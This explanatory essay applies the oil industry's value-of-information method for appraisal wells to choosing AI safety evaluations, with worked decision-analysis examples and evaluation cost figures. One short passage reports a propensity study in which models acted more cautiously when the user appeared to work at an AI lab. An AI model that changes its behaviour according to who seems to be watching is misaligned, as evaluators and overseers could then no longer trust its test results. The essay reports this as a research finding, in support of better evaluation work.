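# Choosing AI safety evaluations by the value-of-information method used for appraisal wells

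## Appraisal wells, AI evaluations and the limited budget

An oil company drills an appraisal well after discovering a field, to learn more about the field before committing to develop it. Appraisal wells are expensive, and no company can drill one everywhere its geologists have doubts. Petroleum engineers therefore estimate, before drilling, how much a well's result would improve the decision about development. They call this the value of information and compare it with the cost of the well.

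Like oil companies choosing appraisal wells, people who test AI systems have to choose which tests to run. An AI evaluation is a planned test meant to inform a judgement about a system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes can all think of more evaluations than they have the money or time to run. The decisions that follow, such as whether to release a powerful model, are hard to reverse, and mistakes can have serious consequences. No published study appears to apply the appraisal-well method to choosing AI evaluations, so anyone who wants to use it has to check, part by part, whether AI testing resembles oil appraisal in the ways that matter.

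### From discovery to development

In exploration, a company drills a wildcat, a well into rock that may or may not hold petroleum. If the wildcat finds some, appraisal follows. *Well definitions*, from Norway's offshore regulator Sodir, defines an appraisal well as one drilled to establish "the extent and size" of a deposit already discovered by a wildcat. Development comes next and costs far more, because the company installs its facilities and drills wells to produce the oil or to inject water and gas that help push it out.

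After a discovery, the company knows the field precisely only at the wildcat well. Gluyas explains in *Petroleum Field Appraisal* that companies often drill exploration wells near the top of the buried structure, where a well can pass right through the oil-bearing rock without meeting the water underneath. In that case, geologists know only that the oil reaches at least that deep. The first appraisal well often goes down the flank of the structure to find the oil-water contact, the depth at which oil gives way to water. Geologists then project that depth across the whole field and work out the volume of rock above it. That volume is commonly the biggest source of uncertainty about how much oil there is. It has no fixed upper limit, unlike porosity (the share of the rock that is empty space), which can only lie between 0 and 1.

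Engineers also use cores and flow tests from appraisal wells to measure the rock's porosity and its permeability, which is how easily fluid moves through it. They look for barriers, such as faults and cemented layers, that split a field into compartments, because a single well cannot drain every compartment. Gluyas warns that pressure data and flow tests can prove that a field has compartments but are rarely thorough enough to prove that it has none, a problem AI evaluators will recognise.

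A field warrants more appraisal when its development plan is harder to change. Offshore, the company builds or adapts a platform for the production it expects, and both enlarging the platform later and building it too big are expensive. Onshore, the company can usually add equipment in stages at little extra cost, and Gluyas notes that it may only need to know whether the field is large enough to be worth developing.

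*Optimising the Rewards of Appraisal Drilling* (Gdula, 1996) describes the value-of-information approach as a way to estimate the economic value that appraisal adds to the development plan. In an example from slides by the Society of Petroleum Evaluation Engineers (SPEE, 2012), a subsurface team expected a well to the oil-water contact to be valuable, but the analysis found that it had no value, because neither possible depth of the contact would have changed the decision to go ahead or the capacity of the facilities. Gdula also pointed to a way of making appraisal cheaper, which is to get the information from a well that has another use. In the Osprey field in the North Sea, one well both injected water to support production and appraised the ground between two structures.

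### What an AI evaluation can test

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's testing methods. The cheapest is the automated capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do. The model answers questions or works through longer tasks, and software grades the answers. Evaluators can test a wide range of capabilities this way, but the format does not mirror how people use a model, and the institute advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

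An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a scaffold, which is software that lets it take many steps towards a goal. In one common format, the tester hides a piece of text in a target computer system, and the agent succeeds if it breaks in and finds the text. Human-uplift trials measure whether people do better at a task with the AI than with existing tools such as an internet search. For misuse, this is close to what a decision-maker wants to know, since the worry is usually about what a person could do with the model's help. However, the trials are slow and need careful design.

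Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model, such as a misuse filter, withstand attempts to get past them. The institute tests both safeguards and abilities with expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time probing the model by hand.

A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice, which can differ a good deal from what it is able to do. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, ran one in 2026. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab.

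A developer can use these results to decide whether to release the model, restrict it to selected users, add safeguards, or delay. A weak result on a safeguard test suggests fixing the safeguard. An alarming capability result might justify restricting access, adding safeguards, or delaying, and a government with the power to do so could require one of these. Some options are easier to undo than others, as with offshore and onshore fields. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can start with a few customers and widen access in stages, but it cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after publishing them.

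Test results sometimes have little bearing on the decision. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, describes how Anthropic judged whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold in the company's safety policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 had maxed out the evaluations that had ruled this out for earlier models, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said the model had not reached the threshold.

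### Probabilities before and after a test

A small example with illustrative numbers helps explain the method's terms. Suppose somebody is about to buy an old house and worries that the drain under the garden has collapsed. Based on the age of the street, she puts the chance at 20%. This is her prior, the probability she holds before seeing a result. A plumber offers to send a camera down. The camera has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it detects nine in ten collapsed drains, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it correctly clears nine in ten sound ones.

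Of 100 such houses, 20 would have a collapsed drain and 80 a sound one. The camera would detect 18 of the collapses and wrongly report a collapse in 8 of the sound drains. That makes 26 reports of a collapse, 18 of them true, so after such a report the buyer should put the chance of a collapse at 18 in 26, or about 69%. This is her posterior, the probability she holds after seeing the result. After a clean report it would be 2 in 74, a little under 3%.

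Whether she should pay for the camera depends on what she would do with the report. If a bad report would make her walk away, the survey saves her from an expensive mistake in some cases and makes her lose a good house in a few others. The survey's worth to her is the average gain over all the cases. If she would pay the asking price regardless of the report, the survey is worth nothing to her, however good the camera. In general, the value of information is the expected value of deciding after seeing the result, minus the expected value of deciding without it, before subtracting what the test costs. "Expected value" means the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

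In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of the collapsed drain might be a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. Low sensitivity would mean that testers often miss the ability when the model has it, and low specificity would mean that they often report it when the model does not have it.

### What evaluations cost

An evaluation costs money to build and run, and it takes up skilled people's time in the weeks before a release. Published figures are easiest to find for running costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across 9 models and 9 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for about $40,000. A run is one attempt at one task, and the average cost per run was less than $2.

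Costs vary widely around that average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found from the leaderboard's costs that running one agent through the study's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800. A full pass of GAIA, a benchmark of 165 general-assistant tasks, costs a median of $140, but the most expensive pass cost $2,829 before any discount for reused text. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an agent that cost almost exactly that much scored only 28.5% on GAIA, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

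A single run is also weak evidence, because agents' results vary between runs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Evaluations were still expensive in September 2026, when running one new model through a nine-test index cost $3,013, according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models.

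A few thousand dollars for a benchmark is a small expense for a frontier developer, given that Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. It takes up much more of the budget of a university group or a small nonprofit, and a government or the public might want such groups to check the developer's own results.

Building a new evaluation costs much more than running an old one. The METR researcher's essay gives the example of 50 new tasks that would each take a human expert 32 hours. To measure how long people need, METR would want two experts to attempt each task. That would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Hacking tests can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that a client had asked the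 evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said his team would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

A finished test also loses its value quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the organisation's newly expanded task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solved almost everything in it. A METR researcher quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* described another suite, built with the research group Epoch, that models seem to have partly saturated during development. In July, Constantin (2026) reported the same problem with hacking tests in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, less than a month before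 a US deadline for new testing standards.

Evaluations also take time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures how long a task a model can handle. METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured, and it cites limited capacity as a reason for such gaps. The AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for its lightest tier of testing, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for its most thorough tier. Uplift trials can take months.

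Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single access point with other testers, which caps how much they can run. Neither a METR-style measurement nor a full round of expert red teaming fits within those limits. More money would not fix this quickly, because the people who do this work are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs somebody to match every role on the development team.

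The budget therefore limits an evaluator at two different times. A year before a release, the evaluator chooses which tests to build, limited mostly by money and expert labour. In the last week, the evaluator can use only tests that already exist and has only days to run them. An oil company's problem is simpler in this respect because it pays for an appraisal well once and the rock does not change during drilling.

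There are three broad positions on how to spend such a budget. The first is to choose evaluations the way an oil company chooses appraisal wells, paying for a test only when its result could improve a decision by more than the test costs. The second is to run a few evaluations and predict the rest from them, which works to the extent that results are correlated. Ndzomga found that shortened agent benchmarks preserve agents' rankings much better than their scores. The third is to test every threat that could do severe harm, even where the expected gain from a test looks small, because an untested threat can go unnoticed until the harm is done.

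## How an oil company values one appraisal well

The value of an appraisal well takes only a few lines to calculate when there is one well, one uncertainty and one decision.

### A field that might be too small

Suppose a company has discovered an oil field that is equally likely to be large or small. Developing it would earn $600 million if it is large and lose $400 million if it is small, and walking away would earn nothing. The numbers in this example are illustrative. If the company has to decide now, it should develop the field, because doing so would earn $100 million on average (half of $600 million minus half of $400 million).

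Suppose a well could reveal the size of the field without error. Half the time the company would learn that the field is large, develop it and earn $600 million, and otherwise it would leave the field undeveloped and earn nothing. It would earn $300 million on average, compared with $100 million without the well, so the well is worth $200 million. This is the value of perfect information, and no well that measures the size of this field can be worth more. If a well costs more than that, the engineers can reject it without further analysis.

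A real well's result can be wrong. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whichever size the field is. After a report of "large", the chance that the field is large is 80%, and developing is worth 0.8 × 600 − 0.2 × 400, or 400. After a report of "small", the chance is only 20%, and developing would lose 200 on average, so the company would not develop the field. Each report is equally likely, so deciding after the well is worth half of 400, or 200. The company could expect 100 without the well, so the well is worth $100 million, half as much as a perfect one.

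If r is the chance that the well's result is correct, the well's value in millions of dollars is 500r − 300, for any r from 0.6 to 1. At 60% the well is worth nothing, because a result of "small" would still leave a 40% chance of a large field, and at 40% developing breaks even. Below 60%, the company would develop whatever the result, so the value stays at zero. If the well costs $60 million, including the cost of delaying the project, its result has to be correct more than 72% of the time for the well to be worth drilling.

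| Chance that the well is right | Value before cost ($ million) | Value after a cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −60 |
| 70% | 50 | −10 |
| 72% | 60 | 0 |
| 80% | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 150 | 90 |
| 100% | 200 | 140 |

A well's value also depends on what the company believed beforehand. If its geologists were already 90% sure that the field was large, even a perfect well would be worth only $40 million, which is less than it costs. The well would be worth most, $240 million, if they put the chance at 40%, because developing the field and walking away would then look equally good. Eidsvik's course slides, *Value of Information in the Earth Sciences*, use a forestry example to make the same point that information is worth most to somebody who is torn between the options.

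An accurate test can be worth little if the options differ little in cost. In one of Eidsvik's exercises, an operator can inject carbon dioxide underground at a cost of 30 or pay a tax of 80. There is a 30% chance that the site leaks, which would add a fine of 60. A perfect test for leaks is worth only 3, because it saves the operator 10 (paying 80 instead of 90) in the 30% of cases where the site leaks. A test that catches 90% of leaks and correctly clears 95% of sound sites is worth about 1.

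### The general formula and where it came from

Vilela Ibarra (2019), in *A holistic approach to assessment of value of information (VOI)*, a doctoral thesis on the oil and gas industry, sets out the general calculation step by step. Analysts list the possible states of the field, s, and give each one a prior probability. They list the company's options, a, and estimate the value v(a, s) of each option in each state. Then they list the results, x, that the well could give, and estimate how likely each result would be in each state. Bayes' theorem converts these estimates into posterior probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

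P(s | x) = P(x | s) × P(s) / P(x)

The value of information is then:

VOI = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) v(a, s)

The part before the minus sign is the expected value of the best option after each result, weighted by the chance of that result, and the part after it is the expected value of the best option now. VOI cannot be negative, because the company can always ignore the result and do what it would have done without it. Valuing an AI evaluation this way would require the same inputs: the possible states of the model, how likely each is, the options, what each would be worth, and how reliable the test is.

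The method came out of American business and engineering schools around 1960. According to *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004), Robert Schlaifer of Harvard published a book in 1959 that applied Bayesian methods to business decisions. In 1961, he and his colleague Howard Raiffa published a detailed mathematical treatment. Ronald Howard of Stanford named the field decision analysis in a 1966 paper.

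In an interview with Fienberg (2008), *The Early Statistical Years*, Raiffa described the underlying problem as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker first chooses which test to run, if any, and chance determines the result. The decision-maker then acts and finally learns the truth, which the tree also treats as a chance outcome. Raiffa started drawing such trees for his less mathematical students, who could not follow the reasoning without them, and he gradually came to depend on them himself.

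Oil was one of the method's first applications. Raiffa recalled advising Jack Grayson, a business student whose thesis was about the financial decisions of wildcatters, who drill in unproven ground. Grayson had planned to describe how wildcatters decide, and with Raiffa's involvement he also considered how they should. Exploratory wells did not fit Raiffa's decision tree neatly, because drilling one is both a test and the final act. An appraisal well usually fits better, since the company drills it before committing to develop, although some appraisal wells, like the one at Osprey, are later used to inject water.

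Raiffa later turned the wildcatter's decision into a textbook problem. In the version used in Harvard University's *Unit IV Case Study*, drilling costs $70,000, and the hole has a 50% chance of being dry, a 30% chance of holding some oil and a 20% chance of holding a lot. After drilling costs, these outcomes are worth −$70,000, $50,000 and $200,000. The wildcatter can first pay $10,000 for a seismic test, which uses sound waves to reveal the structure of the rock underground.

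The exercise does not include a solution. Drilling without the test earns $20,000 on average. With the test, the wildcatter should drill unless the test finds no structure, which raises the average to $32,500 before the cost of the test. The test is worth $12,500, only slightly more than it costs. A perfect test would be worth $35,000.

These averages weight every dollar equally, but the wildcatter does not. He has $100,000 and would pay $60,000 of it to insure against an even chance of losing everything. Analysts can allow for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the decision-maker. Vilela Ibarra found that published oil and gas applications rarely use utility. Most use expected money, which assumes that the company is indifferent to risk.

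### Three wells on one discovery

*Reining In the Data Junkies* (Burdett and Haskett, 2012), a set of slides with presenter's notes, describes how two consultants analysed three proposed wells for the same discovery, including the well to the oil-water contact that turned out to have no value. For each well, they considered whether the result could change the decision to go ahead, the number or position of the development wells, or the capacity of the facilities.

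For the contact well, pressure data suggested a shallow contact and seismic data a deep one, and the difference amounted to a good deal of oil. But the project would make money even with the shallow contact, and the extra oil from a deep one would not repay the cost of bigger facilities. The planned water-injection well was also low enough on the structure to work in both cases. The team's development plan therefore suited either depth, so the team had no use for knowing which was right.

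Another proposed well would have gone into a zone where shallow gas had blurred the seismic image. The team did not know the zone's net-to-gross, the share of the rock layer good enough to produce oil. A low enough figure would have made the project fail, so perfect information would have been valuable. To find out whether a real well would be valuable too, Burdett and Haskett varied its assumed reliability to find the point at which it became worth drilling. The experts then only had to judge whether a well could be that reliable, which is easier than giving an exact figure. The well's result would have had to be right more than 90% of the time, which was nowhere near achievable because net-to-gross varies a lot from place to place and one or two wells cannot establish the average.

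The remaining well would have tested an undrilled block to the east, where three separate layers of sand might each hold oil. The exploration team had counted the well as a success if at least one layer held oil. The chance of that was over 60%, but most of these successes would be a single layer with little oil, and on average they did not justify the well. Burdett and Haskett counted the layers separately and found that the well was worth drilling. The chance of finding oil in two layers was just over 20%, but there would be far more of it, and the company would then add the block to the development.

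An appraisal well can be worth more when the analyst counts its possible results separately. Say, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance of no oil, a 40% chance of one oil-bearing layer and a 20% chance of two or more. Developing the block loses 50 with one layer and earns 80 with two or more. If the analyst groups the successes together, developing after a success loses about 7 on average, so the company would never develop and the well appears to be worth nothing. If the company can act on the number of layers, it develops only when there are at least two, and the well is worth 20% of 80, or 16.

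Burdett and Haskett also warn against hidden safety margins. A company that would accept a 13% return should not put 15% into the model to be careful, because the well's value depends on the lowest return the company would actually accept. In the illustrative field above, subtracting $100 million from both outcomes as a cushion would reduce the value of developing blind to zero and raise the apparent value of the 80% reliable well from $100 million to $150 million. The company might then lose money by paying $120 million for a well worth $100 million.

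This is one case, and Burdett and Haskett worked for a consultancy that advises on such decisions. Still, the oil company's own subsurface team had expected both the contact well and the net-to-gross well to be valuable, and neither was worth drilling for its information.

### Learning more without deciding better

A well adds value by letting the company fit its choice more closely to the field it actually has. Bratvold, Bickel and Lohne (2009), in *Value of Information in the Oil and Gas Industry*, argue that neither reduced uncertainty nor greater confidence has any value in itself, and that "one cannot value information outside of a particular decision context". By this argument, the contact well was not useful merely because it would have reduced a large uncertainty, though many engineers would say it was.

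In the illustrative field, a well that is right 55% of the time would move the chance of a large field from 50% to either 55% or 45%. The company would know slightly more, but would develop the field in both cases. Since drilling the well does not change the rock, the same plan would earn the same money with or without the well. This holds even if the company dislikes risk. A cautious company might pay a lot for a well that would let it avoid a loss, but if it is going to build the same platform anyway, the well does not change its risk of a small field.

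Statisticians who choose where to measure often use other criteria, such as how much a measurement would reduce entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the unknown quantities are. The entropy criterion does not depend on the decision being made. Eidsvik points out a weakness: when there is one exact measurement to make, the criterion always picks the quantity that is hardest to predict, even if that quantity is unrelated to all the others.

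Bratvold and colleagues are right about the decisions that the analyst includes, but leaving one out can make a useful well look worthless. The eastern well had value because it could change the number of development wells. An analyst who considered only whether to go ahead with the project would have missed that value.

A limited drilling budget can also make information valuable. Pickering and Bickel (2006), in *The value of seismic information*, consider an invented oilfield with 12 identical drilling targets, each with a 75% chance of success. Each well costs $5 million, and a successful one adds $50 million. A seismic survey that is right 75% of the time would raise a target's chance to 90% or lower it to 50%. A target with a 50% chance is still worth drilling at those prices, so a company that can afford all 12 wells gains nothing from the survey. If it can afford only six, the survey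 is worth about $45 million because it helps the company choose better targets. Perfect information would be worth about $85 million. Pickering worked for a seismic company, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### How often companies do the calculation

Ferruh Demirmen, a petroleum consultant, applied the method to appraisal wells in *Use of "value of information" concept in justification and ranking* (1996). He proposed using it to rank competing appraisal projects. He also warned that analysts will overvalue information if they ignore that it is often partial or unreliable.

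Companies were slow to adopt the method. In the early 2000s, Coopersmith and Cunningham wrote in *Crossing the "Value of Information Gap" in the Oil Industry* that it had only "a few visionary users". Bratvold and colleagues surveyed Society of Petroleum Engineers publications and also found limited use, which they contrasted with the billions of dollars the industry spends each year on surveys, well tests and other information. Vilela Ibarra wrote in 2019 that very few real applications had appeared in the more than 50 years since Grayson's work, but cited an earlier version of Bratvold's survey for this, so the statement is weak evidence of how much companies used the method in the 2010s.

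Companies probably use the method more than publications suggest, since they have little reason to publish analyses of their own fields. In JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, *Value of Information Methods Assess Surveillance Data From Fields to LNG Plants* says that engineers have considered the value of information in appraisal for some time, but do not always quantify the value of the data they collect from producing fields. Bratvold (2013), in *Decision-Making in Oil & Gas*, noted that Chevron had won a professional award in 2010 for its decision analysis, and judged the industry as a whole "not bad" at it but "also not great".

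Bratvold thinks part of the trouble is that many engineers and geologists treat uncertainty as something to add after the main technical work. He also thinks they worry too much about uncertainty being large and too little about their estimates of it being biased. Bias would directly affect the value of a well. In the illustrative field, a team that was 90% sure the field was large when the evidence supported only 50% would value a perfect well at $40 million instead of $200 million.

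Bratvold also cites a survey in which oil and gas professionals rated how much each source of uncertainty in their investments affects performance. They gave the subsurface 4.4 out of 5 and oil and gas prices 4.3. But 47% wanted more than minor improvements in how thoroughly companies quantify subsurface uncertainty, compared with 29% for prices. One explanation is that people want more data about what their profession already measures.

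If companies seldom do the calculation, some presumably drill too few appraisal wells and others too many. Demirmen wrote in *Subsurface appraisal* (2000) that the amount of appraisal is commonly less than optimal, and that companies find it especially hard to decide whether to continue after drilling one or two appraisal wells. He recommended using the method to decide when to stop as well as whether to start.

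The best figures on too little appraisal come from Westwood (2018), an energy research firm that compared 70 producing fields with the plans their owners had approved. In 43 of them, reserves or production were more than 10% above or below plan because of surprises underground. In 42% of those cases, the company misjudged the pressure support for its producing wells because it was wrong about how they connected with the injection wells or the water in the rock. Of the fields with fewer than five wells into the reservoir before development, 70% missed their plan.

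That suggests under-appraisal but does not prove it. A field can miss its plan even though another well would have cost more than it saved, and Westwood did not estimate what extra wells would have been worth. Over-appraisal is even harder to document, because an unnecessary well adds to the company's costs without causing a visible failure later.

Drilling more wells did not solve the problem either, since 52% of the fields with more than five wells also missed their plan. Westwood found that the location of the wells, the type of data and the timing mattered too. The usual calculation gives limited help with these choices. Vilela Ibarra criticises it for judging a well already proposed, when the company would often do better to consider everything it could measure, including combinations of wells.

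## How a drilling campaign is valued across many possible reservoirs

The field in the last section was either large or small. A real reservoir can differ from the engineers' best guess in thousands of places, so they simulate many complete versions of it and average the value of a measurement over all of them. The company also usually has several candidate wells. To choose among them, engineers have to consider how the result of one well would change the value of drilling the next.

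### Building the ensemble

A realisation is one complete simulated version of the reservoir that fits the data so far. It is a grid of cells, each with its own porosity, permeability and other properties. Engineers represent their uncertainty about the reservoir with a set of many realisations, called an ensemble.

Engineers have measurements of the rock at the wells. To fill in the cells between them, they need a rule for how quickly the rock changes with distance. They usually express it as a variogram, a curve that shows how much two points tend to differ at each distance apart. Eidsvik, Martinelli and Bhattacharjya, in *Sequential information gathering schemes for spatial risk and decision analysis applications*, give the standard formulas for estimating the rock at a place with no well. If ρ is the correlation between the two places, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then:

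expected value = average + ρ × (value at the well − average)

remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose porosity averages 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and engineers measure 26% at a well. Close to the well, where the correlation is 0.9, they should expect 25.4%, give or take 1.7 points. Further away, where the correlation is 0.5, they should expect 23%, give or take 3.5 points. Beyond the correlation range, the distance past which a measurement barely helps predict porosity, they should expect about 20%, give or take 4 points.

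A map of these expected values would be smoother than any real reservoir and would leave out the barriers and channels that determine where the oil flows. Engineers therefore draw values at random. Sequential Gaussian simulation, a common method, visits the empty cells in random order. At each cell it calculates the expected value and spread from the wells and the cells already filled, draws a value from the resulting distribution, and then treats that value as known. Running the program again gives a different reservoir with the same values at the wells. *Adaptive mine planning under geological uncertainty* (2026) uses this method to generate 100 realisations of an ore body from drillhole data and one variogram.

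Engineers also vary quantities that affect the whole field, such as the depth of the oil-water contact and how easily fluid crosses the faults. *Estimating the chance of success of information acquisition* (Botechia, dos Santos and colleagues, 2018) combined such uncertainties into 2,000 models of the Norne field off Norway and kept the 89 that reproduced the field's first four years of production. A newly discovered field has no production history, so engineers can rule out fewer models.

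### Averaging the value of a measurement

Botechia and colleagues illustrate the averaging with three equally likely models of a reservoir and three production plans, each best for one of the models. The table gives each plan's value in each model, in millions of dollars.

| True reservoir | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Gain from knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3,022 | 2,984 | 2,930 | 92 |
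| Model 2 | 3,059 | 3,172 | 3,142 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 2,983 | 3,030 | 3,204 | 0 |
| Average | 3,021 | 3,062 | 3,092 | 41 |

Without more information, the company should choose plan 3, which has the highest average. If it could learn which model is true, it would gain 92, 30 or nothing compared with plan 3, so perfect information is worth 41 on average. If the company paid 41 for that information, it would end up worse off than if it had simply chosen plan 3 in two of the three cases.

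Real measurements do not identify the true model. They are numbers, such as flow rates, that fit some realisations better than others. Barros, Jansen and Van den Hof (2015), in *Value of information in parameter identification and optimization of hydrocarbon reservoirs*, describe a procedure that allows for this:

1. Choose one realisation and treat it as the true reservoir. The remaining realisations represent what the engineers believe.
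2. Find the production plan that earns the most on average across the remaining realisations.
3. Simulate that plan on the true reservoir up to the date of the measurement, and record what the instruments would show, including their errors.
4. Adjust the remaining realisations to fit those simulated measurements.
5. Find the best plan for the rest of the field's life, using the adjusted realisations.
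6. Simulate both the old plan and the new one on the true reservoir, and subtract the value of the old from the value of the new.
7. Repeat all this with each realisation in turn as the truth, and average the differences.

If there are N realisations and Jᵢ is what a plan earns when realisation i is the truth, the result is:

VOI = (1/N) · Σᵢ (Jᵢ with the new plan − Jᵢ with the old plan)

The engineers choose both plans without looking at the truth, and use it only to generate the measurements and score the plans. For some truths the difference is negative, because a noisy measurement sometimes leads to a worse plan. The average includes those cases. Relying on it means assuming that the real reservoir resembles some member of the ensemble.

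Barros and colleagues tested the procedure on a flat model reservoir, 700 metres square, with a well injecting water at the centre and a producing well at each corner. They used 50 realisations of the reservoir, all matching the data at the wells. A plan set the pressure in each of the five wells for ten periods of 150 days. With constant pressures, the field earned $65.1 million on average. Optimising the pressures across the ensemble, without any new data, raised the average to $70.2 million. Measuring the flow rates and the share of water at day 150 was worth another $1.4 million, more than measuring them at any of the other eight dates tested.

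In this test, making a good plan under uncertainty gained $5.1 million, more than three times what the measurements gained. But the measurements were production data from wells already running, so the result can't be used to estimate what an appraisal well is worth. To value an appraisal well with the same procedure, engineers would simulate the rock and pressure data from the proposed location, then revise the plan for developing the field.

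Engineers can also calculate the value of perfect information by assuming that they learn the truth about the reservoir on a given date. This takes much less computing, because they do not adjust the ensemble and they optimise the plan for only one reservoir. In the test, the value of perfect information fell over time because fewer decisions remained to improve. The value of the real measurements came closer to this upper limit as water reached more of the producing wells and made the data more informative.

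The procedure needs a lot of computing. Valuing one measurement date took about 420,000 simulations on a grid of only 441 cells. The 50 starting plans were almost identical because they were based on ensembles that differed by only one realisation. Calculating the starting plan once would have cut the total to about 215,000 simulations. Botechia and colleagues' Norne model has 44,431 active cells, and they optimised plans for only nine representative models out of the 89.

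### Valuing an appraisal well with ready-made plans

Engineers can avoid much of this work by preparing a short list of plans in advance. In *Assessing the expected value of information using candidate production strategies* (2018), Susana Santos of UNISIM, a reservoir research group at the University of Campinas in Brazil, describes this approach for an appraisal well. The study's benchmark reservoir has an undrilled eastern block that may contain oil. If it does, the depth of the oil-water contact there is also uncertain.

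The researchers had 214 equally likely versions of the reservoir and nine development plans. They calculated the value of every plan in every version, 1,926 values in all. To value a test, they used Bayes' theorem to reweight the versions after each possible result and picked the plan with the highest weighted average value, which required no further simulations. The drawback is that the best plan after a test result might not be among the nine.

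An AI evaluator could build a similar table, with possible combinations of abilities, tendencies and safeguards as the rows and release decisions as the columns. But the evaluator would have to fill it in largely by judgement, because there is nothing like a reservoir simulator for AI systems.

Santos called the undrilled block a textbook case for value-of-information analysis, and the well looked attractive beforehand. Santos assumed that the well would be 95% reliable about whether the block held oil and 80% reliable about the contact, and that drilling it would delay the development decision by three months. The project was worth $1,690 million under the best plan without the well and $1,651 million with it, so drilling would lose $39 million. The company could ignore the well's result, but it could not get back the three months. An AI developer that holds up a release to run a test also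 incurs a loss from the delay.

### Stopping or continuing after each result

When there are several possible tests, adding up their separate values can be badly wrong. Two wells that reveal the same thing are worth little more than one. With sequential testing, the company chooses each test after seeing the results of the earlier ones, and it can stop at any point. Eidsvik and colleagues set out the calculation, which can be written compactly as:

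V(D) = max { S(D), maxₖ [ Σᵧ P(y | D) · V(D, y) − cₖ ] }

D stands for the results so far, and S(D) is the expected value of stopping and taking the best action now. The other term is the value of running test k, which costs cₖ and could give any of the results y. V appears on both sides because the company faces the same choice again after the next result. Analysts solve the formula backwards, starting with the cases where the company has run every test and can only act, then those where one test is left, and so on back to the start.

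Eidsvik and colleagues give an example with two carbon-storage sites. Its figures differ from those in the last section's single-site exercise. At each site, a factory owner can either inject carbon dioxide underground, which costs 1, or pay a tax of 2. If a site leaks after injection, the fine is 7 at site 1 and 17 at the larger site 2. The area's geology has a 20% chance of allowing leaks, in which case each site has a 50% chance of leaking. Otherwise neither leaks. Each site therefore has a 10% overall chance of leaking, but a leak at one makes a leak at the other more likely.

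With no test, the owner should inject at site 1, where the expected cost is 1.7, and pay the tax at site 2, where the expected cost of injecting is 2.7. The total value is −3.7. For 0.3 per site, the owner can buy a seismic test that is right 90% of the time. An "open" result suggests a leak, and a "closed" result suggests a sound seal.

Suppose the owner tests site 1 first. There is an 82% chance that the result is closed, which would lower the chance of a leak to about 1% at site 1 and 6% at site 2. If the owner then stops testing, the best choice is still to inject at site 1 and pay the tax at site 2, which gives a value of −3.09, though injecting at site 2 would now cost barely more than the tax. The owner should continue, because testing site 2 as well gives −2.64, including the price of the test. The second result will probably be closed too, and the owner can then inject at both sites.

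If the result at site 1 is open, the chance of a leak rises to 50% there and 28% at site 2. The owner should then pay the tax at both sites, for a total of −4. Another test might clear site 2, but the chance is too small to justify the price. Continuing to test would give −4.09, so the owner should stop.

Eidsvik and colleagues found that starting with site 2 is better at these prices. Their probabilities and costs give the following values for the possible testing plans.

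| Testing plan | Expected value, including tests |
|---|---|
| No test | −3.70 |
| Site 1 only | −3.55 |
| Both sites at once | −3.20 |
| Site 1, then site 2 if the first result is closed | −3.18 |
| Site 2 only | −3.18 |
| Site 2, then site 1 if the first result is open | −3.15 |

When to stop testing depends on which site the owner tests first. If site 2 tests closed, the owner can inject at both sites without further testing. If it tests open, the owner should check whether site 1 is still safe. Most of the gain comes from choosing the right site to test first. Testing site 2 alone gains 0.52 over no test, and the option to test site 1 afterwards adds only about 0.03.

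The option to continue is worth even less when the two sites are unrelated, or when they always leak together. In those cases, the best plan is almost always to decide at the outset whether to buy one test, both or neither. Eidsvik and colleagues found a similar pattern for boreholes in a mine, where testing in sequence helped most when correlations were moderate to high.

### Shortcuts for longer campaigns

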